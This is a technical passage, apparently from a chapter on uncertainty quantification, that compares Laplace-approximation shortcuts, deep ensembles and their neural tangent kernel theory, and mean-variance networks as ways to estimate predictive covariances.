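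Ignoring dependencies between layers can inflate the variance. In the earlier model $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, the two weights belong to different layers, and the data determine only their product. The linearised variance at the training input is 0.097. With separate blocks for the two weights it is 0.190, because each weight's variance is calculated as if that weight were the only source of uncertainty, and the two contributions add. With exact blocks for $L$ layers, the variance cannot exceed $L$ times the full-matrix value, but there is no fixed limit on how far it can fall below that value.

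### Keeping only some of the weights

The neural linear model treats only the last layer as uncertain. The network is $f(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$, where the features $\phi(x)$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the method is ordinary Bayesian linear regression on $w$. With 200 hidden units and a bias, the matrix to invert is only 201×201. Gillis and Trappenberg consider last-layer versions the most practical form of Laplace.

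Fixing the other weights removes their contribution to the variance. It also narrows the distribution of the remaining weights, as an exact measurement of the fixed ones would. In the example, fixing the intercept lowers the variance of the slope from 0.123 to 0.020. The variance of the prediction therefore cannot rise at any input, and *Optimal Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Faller and Martin, 2025) proves the same for every sum or difference of predictions. The result assumes the same noise variance and prior precision in both calculations. Many users retune the prior precision for each shortcut, which can make the variance larger than in the full calculation.

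Correlations have no such ordering. If only the slope is uncertain, all predictions at positive inputs have correlation 1. A last layer with 201 weights is less extreme, but the covariance matrix of any number of predictions still has rank at most 201. The features may also map a distant input close to the training data. Tests far from the data can reveal this.

The Laplace approximation can also use a subnetwork other than the last layer. A weight affects the variance of a prediction through its own variance multiplied by its squared gradient. One established rule, which keeps the weights with the largest approximate posterior variance, can therefore choose weights that contribute almost nothing, because weights with gradients near zero keep the whole prior variance. Raha and colleagues instead keep the weights with the largest average squared gradients, a method they call Gradient-Laplace.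 They proved that, under strong symmetry assumptions about the gradients, this is asymptotically the best choice of a given size, and that choosing by posterior variance is the worst. A second method, Greedy-Laplace, starts with twice as many candidate weights as it will keep and picks from them one at a time, accounting for their dependencies.

The tests measured the average gap between the standard deviations from the full covariance and those from the subnetwork. The network for the song data had 98,801 weights, and the subnetworks kept between 50 and 10,000 of them. As more weights were kept, the gap fell sharply for the new methods but hardly at all for the older rule or for weights taken from the end of the network. The last layer alone did no better than the new methods at a similar size. Results on four small regression benchmarks were similar. On those benchmarks KFAC beat the diagonal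 rule, but it was level with or behind the new methods when they kept a moderate number of weights. The full covariance for the song data used only 2,000 randomly chosen training cases, so the experiment shows more about how well a subnetwork reproduces a covariance dominated by the prior than about how well it reproduces one based on all the data.

The choice of which weights to keep had a large effect in a simulated decision problem, where an agent with a network of 11,001 weights had to find rare high rewards by sampling from its predictive distribution. With 500 weights kept, the cumulative loss relative to the best choices was 8,212 for Gradient-Laplace, 33,796 for the older rule and 43,299 for an agent with no uncertainty. With 100 weights, Gradient-Laplace was no better than keeping the network's last 100 weights, but Greedy-Laplace still did better on average.

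### Keeping some directions instead

A subspace is more flexible than a subset because each retained direction can combine many weights. Faller and Martin found the subspace of a given dimension that gives the covariance closest to the full one, measured by the relative error in the table above. The leading eigenvectors of the predictive covariance at the inputs of interest give the combinations of predictions with the most variance, and each one determines a direction in weight space. Together, these directions give the smallest error possible for an approximation of that rank.

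Finding the best subspace requires the full covariance, so in practice they approximate it:

1. Compute a rough weight covariance $\tilde S$, for example with KFAC.
2. For a subset of the training inputs with gradients $J$, compute $J\tilde S J^\top$ and put its $s$ largest eigenvectors in a matrix $U$.
3. Take the $s$ columns of $P=\tilde S J^\top U$ as the directions.
4. Compute the predictive covariance with all the training data but only these directions, as $J_*P\,(P^\top S^{-1}P)^{-1}P^\top J_*^\top$, where $J_*$ holds the gradients at the test inputs.

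The last step doesn't require computing $S^{-1}$ in full, because a program can add up the small matrix $P^\top S^{-1}P$ in batches. But $P$ has to fit in memory, and it takes four gigabytes for a million weights and 1,000 directions.

They tested this on four regression data sets with networks of about 18,000 weights. The ideal subspace often came close to the full covariance with a number of dimensions less than 1% of the number of weights. The practical version generally came closer than subsets did. The exception was a data set on the energy use of buildings, where about nine in ten weights had almost no gradient and a subset could omit them. On a small image classifier, the subsets did much worse, needing more than 9,000 of the 12,458 weights before the error fell substantially.

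When the full covariance is infeasible to compute, Faller and Martin compare subspaces by the sum of the variances and prefer the one with the largest sum. This works because a subspace cannot give a larger sum than the full covariance. Diagonal and KFAC curvature can, so this would be a bad rule for them.

They also found that the likelihood of held-out data is a poor way to rank the methods. It usually fell as they added directions and was lowest for the full covariance. Suppose the epistemic variance is a constant $v$. The held-out likelihood is highest when $v$ equals the average squared test error minus the assumed noise variance. If the noise variance is estimated from the network's residuals and the network does not overfit, that difference is about zero, so the method with the least epistemic variance scores best.

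The choice of which directions to keep matters. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep those in which the loss curves most steeply. The data determine these directions best, so they have the smallest posterior variance. In the two-weight example, keeping only the steepest direction preserves 97% of the variance at 1.5, between the data, but 26% at 4 and 1% at 0. When Edeling and Coveney kept 50 of the 2,701 directions of a small network, their linearised 95% intervals covered about 75% of held-out data after training on 100 cases and about 40% after training on 1,000. These intervals include only the variance of $f$. If the held-out outcomes include noise, intervals from the exact covariance would also cover too few of them, and fewer still as the training set grows. These figures therefore don't show how much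 coverage was lost by dropping directions.

One proposed remedy is to divide the data term of the posterior by the number of training cases. Two directions were then enough to reach the target coverage, but the intervals barely changed when the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 cases. A variance that doesn't depend on the amount of data may still give useful intervals for outcomes, but it can't serve as a reference for epistemic uncertainty.

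### Approximating the kernel

The Gaussian process form of linearised Laplace allows the same sparse approximations as any other Gaussian process. The Nyström method picks $m$ training points at random and replaces the tangent kernel with the part that these points account for, which is the matrix $Q$ from the earlier discussion of inducing inputs. Using $Q$ throughout keeps only the weight directions given by the gradients at the $m$ points, so it can only shrink the variance, as the table shows.

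VaLLA (variational linearised Laplace approximation) uses inducing inputs but keeps the exact prior variance for the test values. It takes the trained network's prediction as the mean. With the best variational parameters, its covariance is the DTC formula given earlier, so it adds back the prior uncertainty that the inducing inputs do not explain. This usually inflates the variance. In the example, it gives 1.035 instead of 0.860 at $x=4$, but 0.072 instead of 0.088 at the inducing input, so it is not a strict upper limit.

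*Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* reports the same pattern on a one-dimensional regression problem. With the noise and prior variances taken from full linearised Laplace, VaLLA mostly overstated the predictive variance, and a Nyström method called ELLA understated it. VaLLA came close to the full result with fewer points. When VaLLA tuned its own prior variance, it understated the predictive variance.

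### Drawing samples by optimisation

Another approach draws samples from the Laplace posterior without forming any covariance matrix. Draw weights $\theta_0$ from the prior and artificial noise $\varepsilon_i$ for each training case, then minimise

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_i - g(x_i)^\top\theta\big)^2 + \delta\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

The minimiser is $S\,(J^\top\varepsilon/\sigma^2+\delta\theta_0)$, where $J$ holds the training gradients. Its covariance is exactly $S$. Multiplying each sample by the gradients at the test inputs gives a draw of the prediction errors. Averaging the products of errors at each pair of test inputs over many samples estimates the predictive covariance.

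This method keeps all dependencies between weights, so the covariance is right on average if the optimiser converges. Stopping early leaves too much prior variance in directions the data determine weakly if the optimiser starts at $\theta_0$, and too little if it starts at zero. Even after convergence, the standard error with 64 samples is about 18% for each variance and about 0.12 for a correlation near zero.

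According to *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, drawing one sample with this method takes as much computation as training the original network. The method also gives no direct estimate of the marginal likelihood, so tuning the prior variance requires alternating between sampling and updating the variance. The published neural network tests the chapter describes covered only classification.

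### Fitting a variance around the network's mean

VaLLA belongs to a group of methods that leave the predictions alone and learn only a covariance. Tuning such a model in the usual way fails. For a training case with outcome $y$, fixed prediction $m$ and epistemic variance $v$, the variational objective contains

$$-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Since $m$ is fixed, a larger $v$ only lowers the objective, so the prior variance shrinks to zero. VaLLA therefore uses an objective that averages the likelihood before taking its logarithm, and stops training when the validation score gets worse.

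The following results are for networks with three hidden layers of 200 units, on flight delays, the song data and taxi fares. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of test data. Calibration error is the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over all levels. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Flights: NLL | Flights: calibration error | Songs: NLL | Songs: calibration error | Taxis: NLL | Taxis: calibration error |
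|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, no epistemic part | 5.087 | 0.158 | 3.674 | 0.164 | 3.763 | 0.227 |
| Diagonal | 5.096 | 0.144 | 3.650 | 0.122 | 3.714 | 0.270 |
| KFAC | 5.097 | 0.144 | 3.650 | 0.121 | 3.705 | 0.270 |
| Last layer | 5.097 | 0.144 | 3.650 | 0.120 | 3.718 | 0.270 |
| ELLA | 5.086 | 0.158 | 3.674 | 0.164 | 3.753 | 0.227 |
| VaLLA, 200 inducing inputs | 4.918 | 0.107 | 3.493 | 0.076 | 3.280 | 0.188 |

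VaLLA did best on both scores, but not on a third, the continuous ranked probability score. On taxi fares it scored 3.99, worse than the 3.75 from constant noise alone. The diagonal, KFAC and last-layer results are almost identical even though these methods discard very different dependencies, so we can't tell from these scores which covariance is closest to the full one. Nobody computed the full covariance, because the data sets were too large.

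The fixed-mean Gaussian process replaces the tangent kernel with a kernel of the user's choice, and needs only the network's predictions, not its gradients. It also trains a second Gaussian process with the same kernel but its own mean, so that the kernel has to fit the data as well and the variance doesn't collapse. With a squared-exponential kernel, it beat VaLLA, ELLA and last-layer KFAC on all three data sets and all three scores, most clearly on calibration. On a one-dimensional problem its variances were close to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is accurate but needs a lot of computation, while linearised Laplace overstated the variance. However, this covariance is a poor way to check a network against a Gaussian process, because it comes from a Gaussian process itself, and with similar kernels the two will tend to agree whatever the network has learned.

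*Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also keeps the network's mean, but places Gaussian processes on its individual activations. On most data sets, the variational version beat the Laplace approximation on at least one uncertainty score.

The self-supervised Laplace approximation, which Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, skips the distribution over the weights. It adds the network's own prediction at a new input to the training data, refits, and measures three changes: in the log-likelihood, in the log-prior and in the log-determinant of the curvature. Together they approximate the log of the predictive density at that prediction. For a linear model with Gaussian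 noise and a flat prior, refitting changes nothing, and the sum is

$$-\tfrac12\log 2\pi\sigma^2 - \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big) = -\tfrac12\log 2\pi(\sigma^2+v),$$

which is the peak of a Gaussian with the correct total variance. The method avoids sampling the weights, and an approximate version also avoids refitting, but the curvature remains in the third term. Rodemann and colleagues report better calibration than classical Laplace approximations on simulated and real regression tasks. The result is a density for one prediction at a time, so it provides no covariance between predictions.

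### Which shortcut to use, and how to check it

| Situation | Method | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand training cases, any network | Full covariance, inverting the matrix over cases | None beyond the linearisation |
| Up to about 20,000 weights, any amount of data | Full covariance, inverting the matrix over weights | None beyond the linearisation |
| Larger on both counts, covariances between predictions needed | Subspace built from KFAC | Variances too small |
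| Quick error bars near the training data | Last layer | Variances too small |
| Intervals for outcomes, no reference needed | Fixed-mean Gaussian process | Depends on the chosen kernel |
| Tens of millions of weights and a large computing budget | Samples by optimisation | Random error, larger if the optimiser stops early |

For a large network, two shortcuts together can bracket the full linearised Laplace variance. With the same trained weights, noise variance and prior precision, restricting the approximation to a subspace of the weights gives variances that are too small, and using a random subset of the training cases gives variances that are too large. If another method's variance for the same network lies outside this range, it also differs from the full variance.

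A shortcut should first be tested on a small network of the same type, with a few thousand weights (such as two hidden layers of 50 units), for which the full covariance can be computed. The test uses the same noise variance and prior precision for both methods and compares their variances and correlations at inputs near the data, in gaps and far away. The relative error alone is not enough because the largest variances dominate it. In the two-weight example, the best single direction has a relative error of only 0.12, but its variance at 1.5 is less than a twentieth of the correct value.

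A disagreement with the shortcut is evidence against a network only if it is larger than the shortcut's errors on the small model could explain. If the shortcut understates the variance in a gap in the data by 40%, a network whose variance there is 67% above the shortcut's may be exactly right. The errors can also be larger on the full-size network. In the image experiments of Raha and colleagues, the difference between their two selection rules grew with network size, so it is worth repeating the check on the large network with 2,000 of its training cases, few enough to compute the full covariance.

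## Comparing a deep ensemble with the Gaussian process it resembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks usually agree near the data and disagree further away, and practitioners treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised the method in 2017. It requires repeated training but no curvature matrix. It doesn't specify a prior or a posterior, so it isn't obvious which covariance the ensemble should reproduce. For very wide networks, the ensemble's covariance has a closed form that closely resembles a Gaussian process posterior covariance but generally isn't one.

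### Reading a covariance off the ensemble

If $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are the trained networks and $\bar f$ is their average, the ensemble's covariance between two inputs is

$$\hat\Sigma(x,x') = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)\big(f_m(x')-\bar f(x')\big).$$

This covariance leaves out any noise variance the networks predict. Some recipes divide by $M$ instead of $M-1$, including the one in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020). With five members, this makes the variance 20% too small on average.

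The ensemble's variance estimate is also very noisy. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for very wide networks the sample variance of $M$ members follows a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom, scaled so that its mean is the true variance. The relative standard error of the sample variance is therefore $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$.

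| Members | Relative standard error of a variance | Range of 95% of estimates, as a multiple of the true variance | Standard error of a correlation near zero | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.79 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.11 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.23 | 19 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.64 to 1.43 | 0.14 | 49 |

With five members, a variance estimate that is a quarter of the reference value, or twice it, is not evidence of an error. Correlation estimates are even less reliable. If two predictions are truly uncorrelated, a five-member ensemble gives an estimated correlation beyond ±0.5 about 39% of the time.

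The last column matters when there are many test inputs. Subtracting the average leaves at most $M-1$ independent deviations, so five members give a covariance matrix of rank at most four, however many test inputs there are. At 100 inputs, at least 96 independent combinations of the predictions have exactly zero variance. The matrix then has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance used earlier to check a Gaussian process is undefined unless we add a noise variance.

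The errors in the variance estimates at two inputs have a correlation equal to the square of the predictive correlation between those inputs, so they are almost independent when the inputs are far apart. Five networks can therefore give a fair estimate of the average variance over many scattered inputs, though not of the variance at any one of them.

### Two kernels for a very wide network

Take a network with one input, $n$ hidden units and activation function $\phi$,

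$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\phi(w_jx),$$

and draw all the weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ independently from a standard Gaussian. Before training, $f(x)$ is a sum of $n$ independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its values at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as $n$ grows, which makes the random network a Gaussian process with kernel

$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(wx)\,\phi(wx')\big].$$

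This is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Radford Neal found this limit for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s, and groups led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews extended it to deep networks in 2018. Guo derives the deep case by computing each layer's covariance from the previous layer's.

Training involves a second kernel, the tangent kernel $T$, this time with the gradients taken at the random starting weights. The gradient with respect to $a_j$ is $\phi(w_jx)/\sqrt n$, and the one with respect to $w_j$ is $a_j\phi'(w_jx)\,x/\sqrt n$. Summing the products of the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ over all units gives

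$$T(x,x') = K(x,x') + xx'\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(wx)\,\phi'(wx')\big].$$

The last layer contributes exactly $K$, and the earlier layer adds the rest. The same split holds for deep networks.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that $T$ stops depending on the random weights as the width grows, and that it stays constant during training. The total distance the weights move stays bounded as their number grows, so each one barely changes. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues restate the reason in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026). The gradients keep their size as the width $n$ grows, while the second derivatives shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A very wide network therefore trains like a model that is linear in its weights, as Lee and colleagues proved in 2019. These results assume squared-error loss, small learning rates and the scaling by $1/\sqrt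 n$ in the formula above.

### The covariance of a very wide ensemble

Let $f_0$ be the network before training. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients at the training inputs, so the function can change only by a weighted sum of the kernel values $T(x,x_i)$. Training without a penalty continues until the network passes through every measurement, which fixes the weights of that sum:

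$$f_\infty(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + A\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad A = T_{*X}T_{XX}^{-1}.$$

Rearranged, this is $Ay$ plus $f_0(x_*) - Af_0(X)$. The first part is the same for every member. The second is random because $f_0$ is a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel $K$, and its covariance is the limiting ensemble covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{ens}} = K_{**} - A K_{X*} - K_{*X}A^\top + A K_{XX}A^\top .$$

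The posterior covariance of a noise-free Gaussian process with kernel $K$ has the same form, with the weights $B = K_{*X}K_{XX}^{-1}$ in place of $A$. If $T$ is a multiple of $K$, then $A = B$ and the ensemble draws exact samples from that posterior. This happens in the network above if $\phi$ is the identity, since then $K = xx'$ and $T = 2xx'$. Otherwise the mean $Ay$ is the posterior mean for the prior kernel $T$, while the randomness comes from initial functions with covariance $K$. One could construct a kernel that reproduces both the ensemble's mean and its covariance for a given training set, but it would change with the training inputs and so couldn't serve as a prior.

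An example with one training input shows how large the differences are. Suppose $K$ gives the training and test inputs a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.5, and $T$ gives them a variance of 2 each and a covariance of 0.8. With no noise, the variance at the test input is as follows.

- For the NNGP posterior it is $1 - 0.5^2/1 = 0.75$.
- For the ensemble, $A = 0.8/2 = 0.4$ and the variance is $1 - 2\times0.4\times0.5 + 0.4^2 = 0.76$.
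- For the posterior with prior kernel $T$ it is $2 - 0.8^2/2 = 1.68$.

He and colleagues proved that this ordering is general. The excess of the ensemble over the NNGP posterior is $(A-B)K_{XX}(A-B)^\top$, which is never negative because $B$ gives the smallest possible variance for functions drawn from $K$. In the example it is $(0.4-0.5)^2 = 0.01$. To compare the ensemble with the tangent-kernel posterior, write $D=T-K$ for the contribution of the earlier layers. The posterior exceeds the ensemble by

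$$D_{**} - AD_{X*} - D_{*X}A^\top + AD_{XX}A^\top ,$$

which is itself the covariance of a random quantity and so gives no prediction a negative variance. Here it is $1 - 2\times0.4\times0.3+0.16 = 0.92$. The ordering also applies to sums and differences of predictions, though not to correlations.

The choice of reference matters a great deal, because the same ensemble agrees almost perfectly with one Gaussian process but gives less than half the variance of the other. Depth can widen the gap, since $T$ is ten times $K$ in a linear network with ten layers of weights.

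Unlike a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, a wide ensemble can also become less certain after an extra measurement. If $K$'s covariance in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the variance at the test input would be 1 before training and $1-0.08+0.16=1.08$ afterwards.

### Supplying the missing variance

He and colleagues start each member from a function with the right covariance. They draw a second set of random weights, set its last layer to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. They then add the fixed function

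$$\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top\theta^*$$

to the network's output throughout training. Its covariance in the wide limit is exactly $D$, so $f_0+\delta$ is a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel $T$. The gradients used in training don't change because $\delta$ has no trainable weights. After training, each member is a sample from the tangent-kernel posterior, and in the example the variance rises from 0.76 to 1.68. Automatic differentiation computes $\delta$ in one forward pass, at about three times the cost of an ordinary one. The program can store the results for the training data.

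Noisy measurements require two more changes. The first is a penalty $\sigma^2\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ on the distance from the starting weights, added to the sum of squared errors. It replaces $T_{XX}^{-1}$ by $(T_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$ in the formula for $A$. Earlier authors had assumed that a wide network still trains like a linear model under this penalty, and Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) proved it in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*. The second is to add fresh random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each member's training outcomes. Together, these changes form the method of randomised priors, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed for reinforcement learning.

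The table shows what each step does to the example when the noise variance is 0.1.

| Method | Variance at the training input | Variance at the test input |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | 0.091 | 0.773 |
| Ensemble that fits the data exactly | 0 | 0.760 |
| Ensemble with the penalty | 0.002 | 0.764 |
| Ensemble with the penalty and fresh noise | 0.093 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble with the penalty, fresh noise and $\delta$ (equal to the tangent-kernel posterior) | 0.095 | 1.695 |

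Without fresh noise, the ensemble has almost no variance at the training input, although the posterior variance there after one noisy measurement is about 0.09 under either prior. All the members are trained on the same measurement with the same error, so their predictions agree there. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains the problem in frequentist terms. An ensemble's spread comes only from randomness in training, while the bootstrap also includes variation from sampling the data. Random initial weights do not replace that variation.

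Plenk and colleagues find the same shortfall in classification. Even if $K$ and $T$ were equal, the Laplace covariance would never be smaller than their approximation to the ensemble's. For regression the difference is $\sigma^2AA^\top$, which is exactly the variance that fresh noise adds. Ordinary weight decay can't replace the penalty because it pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the linear theory holds only near the starting weights.

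### How well the corrected ensemble works

He and colleagues tested the correction on a function for which they could compute both kernels. The 20 training points lay in two clusters on the curve $x\sin x$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. For each method, they trained 20 networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the ensemble with the added function matched the variance of the tangent-kernel posterior. The NNGP posterior, the standard ensemble and the randomised priors all gave narrower intervals, which were overconfident away from the data. The evidence is a set of plots, and with 20 members each variance estimate has a standard error of 32%, so a moderate mismatch would have been hard to see. In small ensembles, the added function also made the average prediction less accurate, because it adds randomness to every member.

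The second test used the Flight Delays data, which are in date order. He and colleagues trained on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 and tested on blocks of 100,000 flights, the first immediately after the training data and the last starting at the five-millionth flight. Each ensemble had five networks with four hidden layers of 100 units, and each network also predicted the noise variance. The corrected ensembles had a slightly worse likelihood than standard ones on test data close to the training period, but did better as the data drifted away. At every confidence threshold, they also made smaller errors than standard ones on the predictions they were most confident about.

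This result agrees with the theory, in which the correction widens the distribution. It doesn't show that either covariance is right, because wider intervals, whatever their origin, hurt slightly when the test data resemble the training data and help when errors grow. The networks were also narrow and trained with early stopping, so they didn't meet the conditions of the proof.

### Estimating the tangent-kernel posterior by gradient descent

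Another route computes the posterior covariance without drawing samples from it. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the term that the Gaussian process formula subtracts from the prior covariance. If $T_{XX}=U\Lambda U^\top$ is the eigendecomposition of the tangent kernel on the training inputs, and $A$ includes the noise variance, this term is

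$$T_{*X}(T_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}T_{X*} = (AU)\Lambda(AU)^\top + \sigma^2AA^\top .$$

Each column of $AU$ is what a wide network predicts after training on an eigenvector as if it were a set of outcomes. The procedure is then:

1. Compute the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel with a partial decomposition of the gradient matrix, which a program never has to store in full.
2. Train one network on each eigenvector, with the penalty on the distance from the starting weights. Correct for the starting function by adding its values to the targets and subtracting it from the predictions.
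3. Multiply the predictions by the eigenvalues as in the formula, and subtract the result from the tangent kernel at the test inputs.
4. Either estimate $\sigma^2AA^\top$ by training more networks on pure noise, or leave it out and accept an upper bound.

On a one-dimensional problem, five such networks without the noise term gave a plot similar to the exact posterior. In the one-point example, leaving out the noise term raises the variance only slightly at the test input, from 1.695 to 1.710, but nearly doubles it at the training input, from 0.095 to 0.186. The shortcut is therefore least reliable near the data. Omitting eigenvectors also raises the variance. As with weight decay, the right penalty coefficient depends on whether the loss sums or averages the squared errors.

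Later methods obtain the same quantities with less computation. In random network distillation, a network is trained to match a second network with fixed random weights, and its error at a new input indicates how unfamiliar the input is. Zanger and colleagues proved that for very wide networks, half the average squared error over $M-1$ outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an $M$-member ensemble. By the same result, half the average product of the errors at two inputs estimates the covariance of the ensemble's predictions there. A different choice of random target gives samples from the tangent-kernel posterior. In their tests on networks trained on ten points, the mismatch between the distillation and ensemble estimates shrank sharply with width.

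*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) gets the variance of an infinite ensemble at one input from a single network trained to predict kernel values. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) linearise a trained network and sample by gradient descent, which approximates the Gaussian process behind linearised Laplace. Their method therefore doesn't need infinite-width theory to supply the kernel.

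### What changes at finite width

At finite width, each ensemble member starts with a slightly different tangent kernel. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the ensemble's predictive variance into parts. One part comes from the random starting function and approaches $\Sigma_{\text{ens}}$ as the width grows. Others come from the random kernel, alone or combined with the starting function, and shrink in proportion to one over the width. The remainder shrinks in proportion to one over the width squared.

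The kernel part depends on the measured outcomes, unlike the covariance of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters. If the weight $A$ in the noise-free example varies between members with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the starting function, it adds $0.05^2(y^2+1)$ to the variance. For an outcome of 1 this is 0.005, which is negligible next to 0.76, but for an outcome of 10 it is 0.25. Standardising the outcomes before training keeps this part small.

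Kobayashi and colleagues also built ensembles with only one source of randomness, which can be used to find where an ensemble's variance comes from. Subtracting each network's starting function leaves only the kernel noise. Giving all members the same starting weights and adding a different fixed random function to each leaves only the noise in the starting function. In a plot for 300 linearised networks of width 512, the variance from the starting function grew with distance from the data, while the variance from the kernel noise depended mainly on direction. Both sources still affected networks trained in the ordinary way, including a large image classifier. But training a real network moves its variance away from the linear prediction by about as much as the kernel noise itself, so the theory can't usefully go beyond these terms. The proof assumes that the kernel changes during training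 in proportion to one over the width, which experiments support but nobody had proved.

### Networks that learn features

The tangent kernel stays fixed only because the features hardly change during training, but practical networks learn their features. Other scalings of the weights and learning rates allow features to change even at infinite width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that in one such limit the starting function is exactly zero. All the variance in $\Sigma_{\text{ens}}$ comes from the starting function, so an infinitely wide ensemble with this scaling has none of that variance.

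*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that the variance over starting seeds is inversely related to width in feature-learning networks, and that networks with the tangent-kernel scaling lack this consistency across widths. According to *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023), stronger feature learning brings finite networks closer to their infinite-width limit. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapses in wider models, from simple networks to large image models. He suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averaging ten independent networks cuts the variance to a tenth, so the members of an ensemble of such averages would differ little. Splitting large models into different sub-models recovered some of the lost uncertainty.

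If an ensemble's variance is inversely proportional to width, going from 256 units to 1,024 cuts it to a quarter on the same data, while the tangent-kernel posterior for the same architecture would hardly change. That would be a serious problem for interpreting disagreement between ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty. As of early 2026, Zanger and colleagues still listed the behaviour of finite networks that learn features as an open question.

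A comparison should therefore test the wide-network theory and the ensemble separately. The Neural Tangents library computes $K$ and $T$ for many simple architectures, and from them $\Sigma_{\text{ens}}$ for the training recipe used. If the ensemble differs from $\Sigma_{\text{ens}}$ by more than its sampling error, the networks are too narrow or have learned features, and neither kernel describes them. If they agree, any remaining gap between the ensemble and a posterior comes from the mismatch between $K$ and $T$ or from the missing noise, and the corrections above remove it. When the kernels are unavailable, training a second ensemble at four times the width is a check that takes less work. Twenty members at each width, with the variances averaged over many scattered inputs, are enough to detect a fourfold drop.

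## Checking a covariance that the network outputs itself

A network can output a variance directly, without a Laplace approximation or an ensemble to add uncertainty from outside. A mean-variance network, which David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed in 1994, has one output for the prediction $\mu(x)$ and another for a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. If the network predicts several outcomes for each input, the second output becomes a covariance matrix. The members of the flight-delay ensembles described earlier were mean-variance networks.

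### What the output estimates

Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the outcomes under a Gaussian. For one training point, this is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} .$$

This loss is on average lowest where $\sigma^2(x)$ equals the noise variance, or the average squared error if the mean is wrong. The network's variance therefore corresponds to the noise variance in a Gaussian process, not to $\Sigma_*$. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, point out that an ordinary Gaussian process has constant noise, so its variance changes with the input only through the epistemic part. In the straight-line example, a perfect mean-variance network outputs 0.25 at every input. It would look badly wrong in both scale and ordering if compared with the epistemic variances of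 0.04 at $x=1$ and 0.16 at $x=2$.

### Why likelihood training can spoil the mean

Each training point pulls on the mean by an amount equal to its error divided by its predicted variance. If two points have equal errors but predicted variances of 0.1 and 10, the first pulls 100 times as hard. This weighting is right if the variances describe real noise, because precise measurements should count for more. But early in training, a large predicted variance often means only that the network hasn't fitted that region yet.

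*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrates the problem on the curve $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. With squared-error training, the network fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates. With likelihood training, it still missed part of the curve after ten million. The network first fits a straight line and raises the variance to match the errors. Where it then begins to follow the curve, the variance shrinks and the gradients from those points grow. Once the variance matches the squared error, the size of a point's gradient with respect to the predicted mean is one over its error, so a point with an error of 0.01 has a gradient 28 times as large as one with an error of 0.28. This has the same effect as sampling the training points unevenly. In the region that the network never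 fitted, the effective chance of drawing a point fell to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under even sampling.

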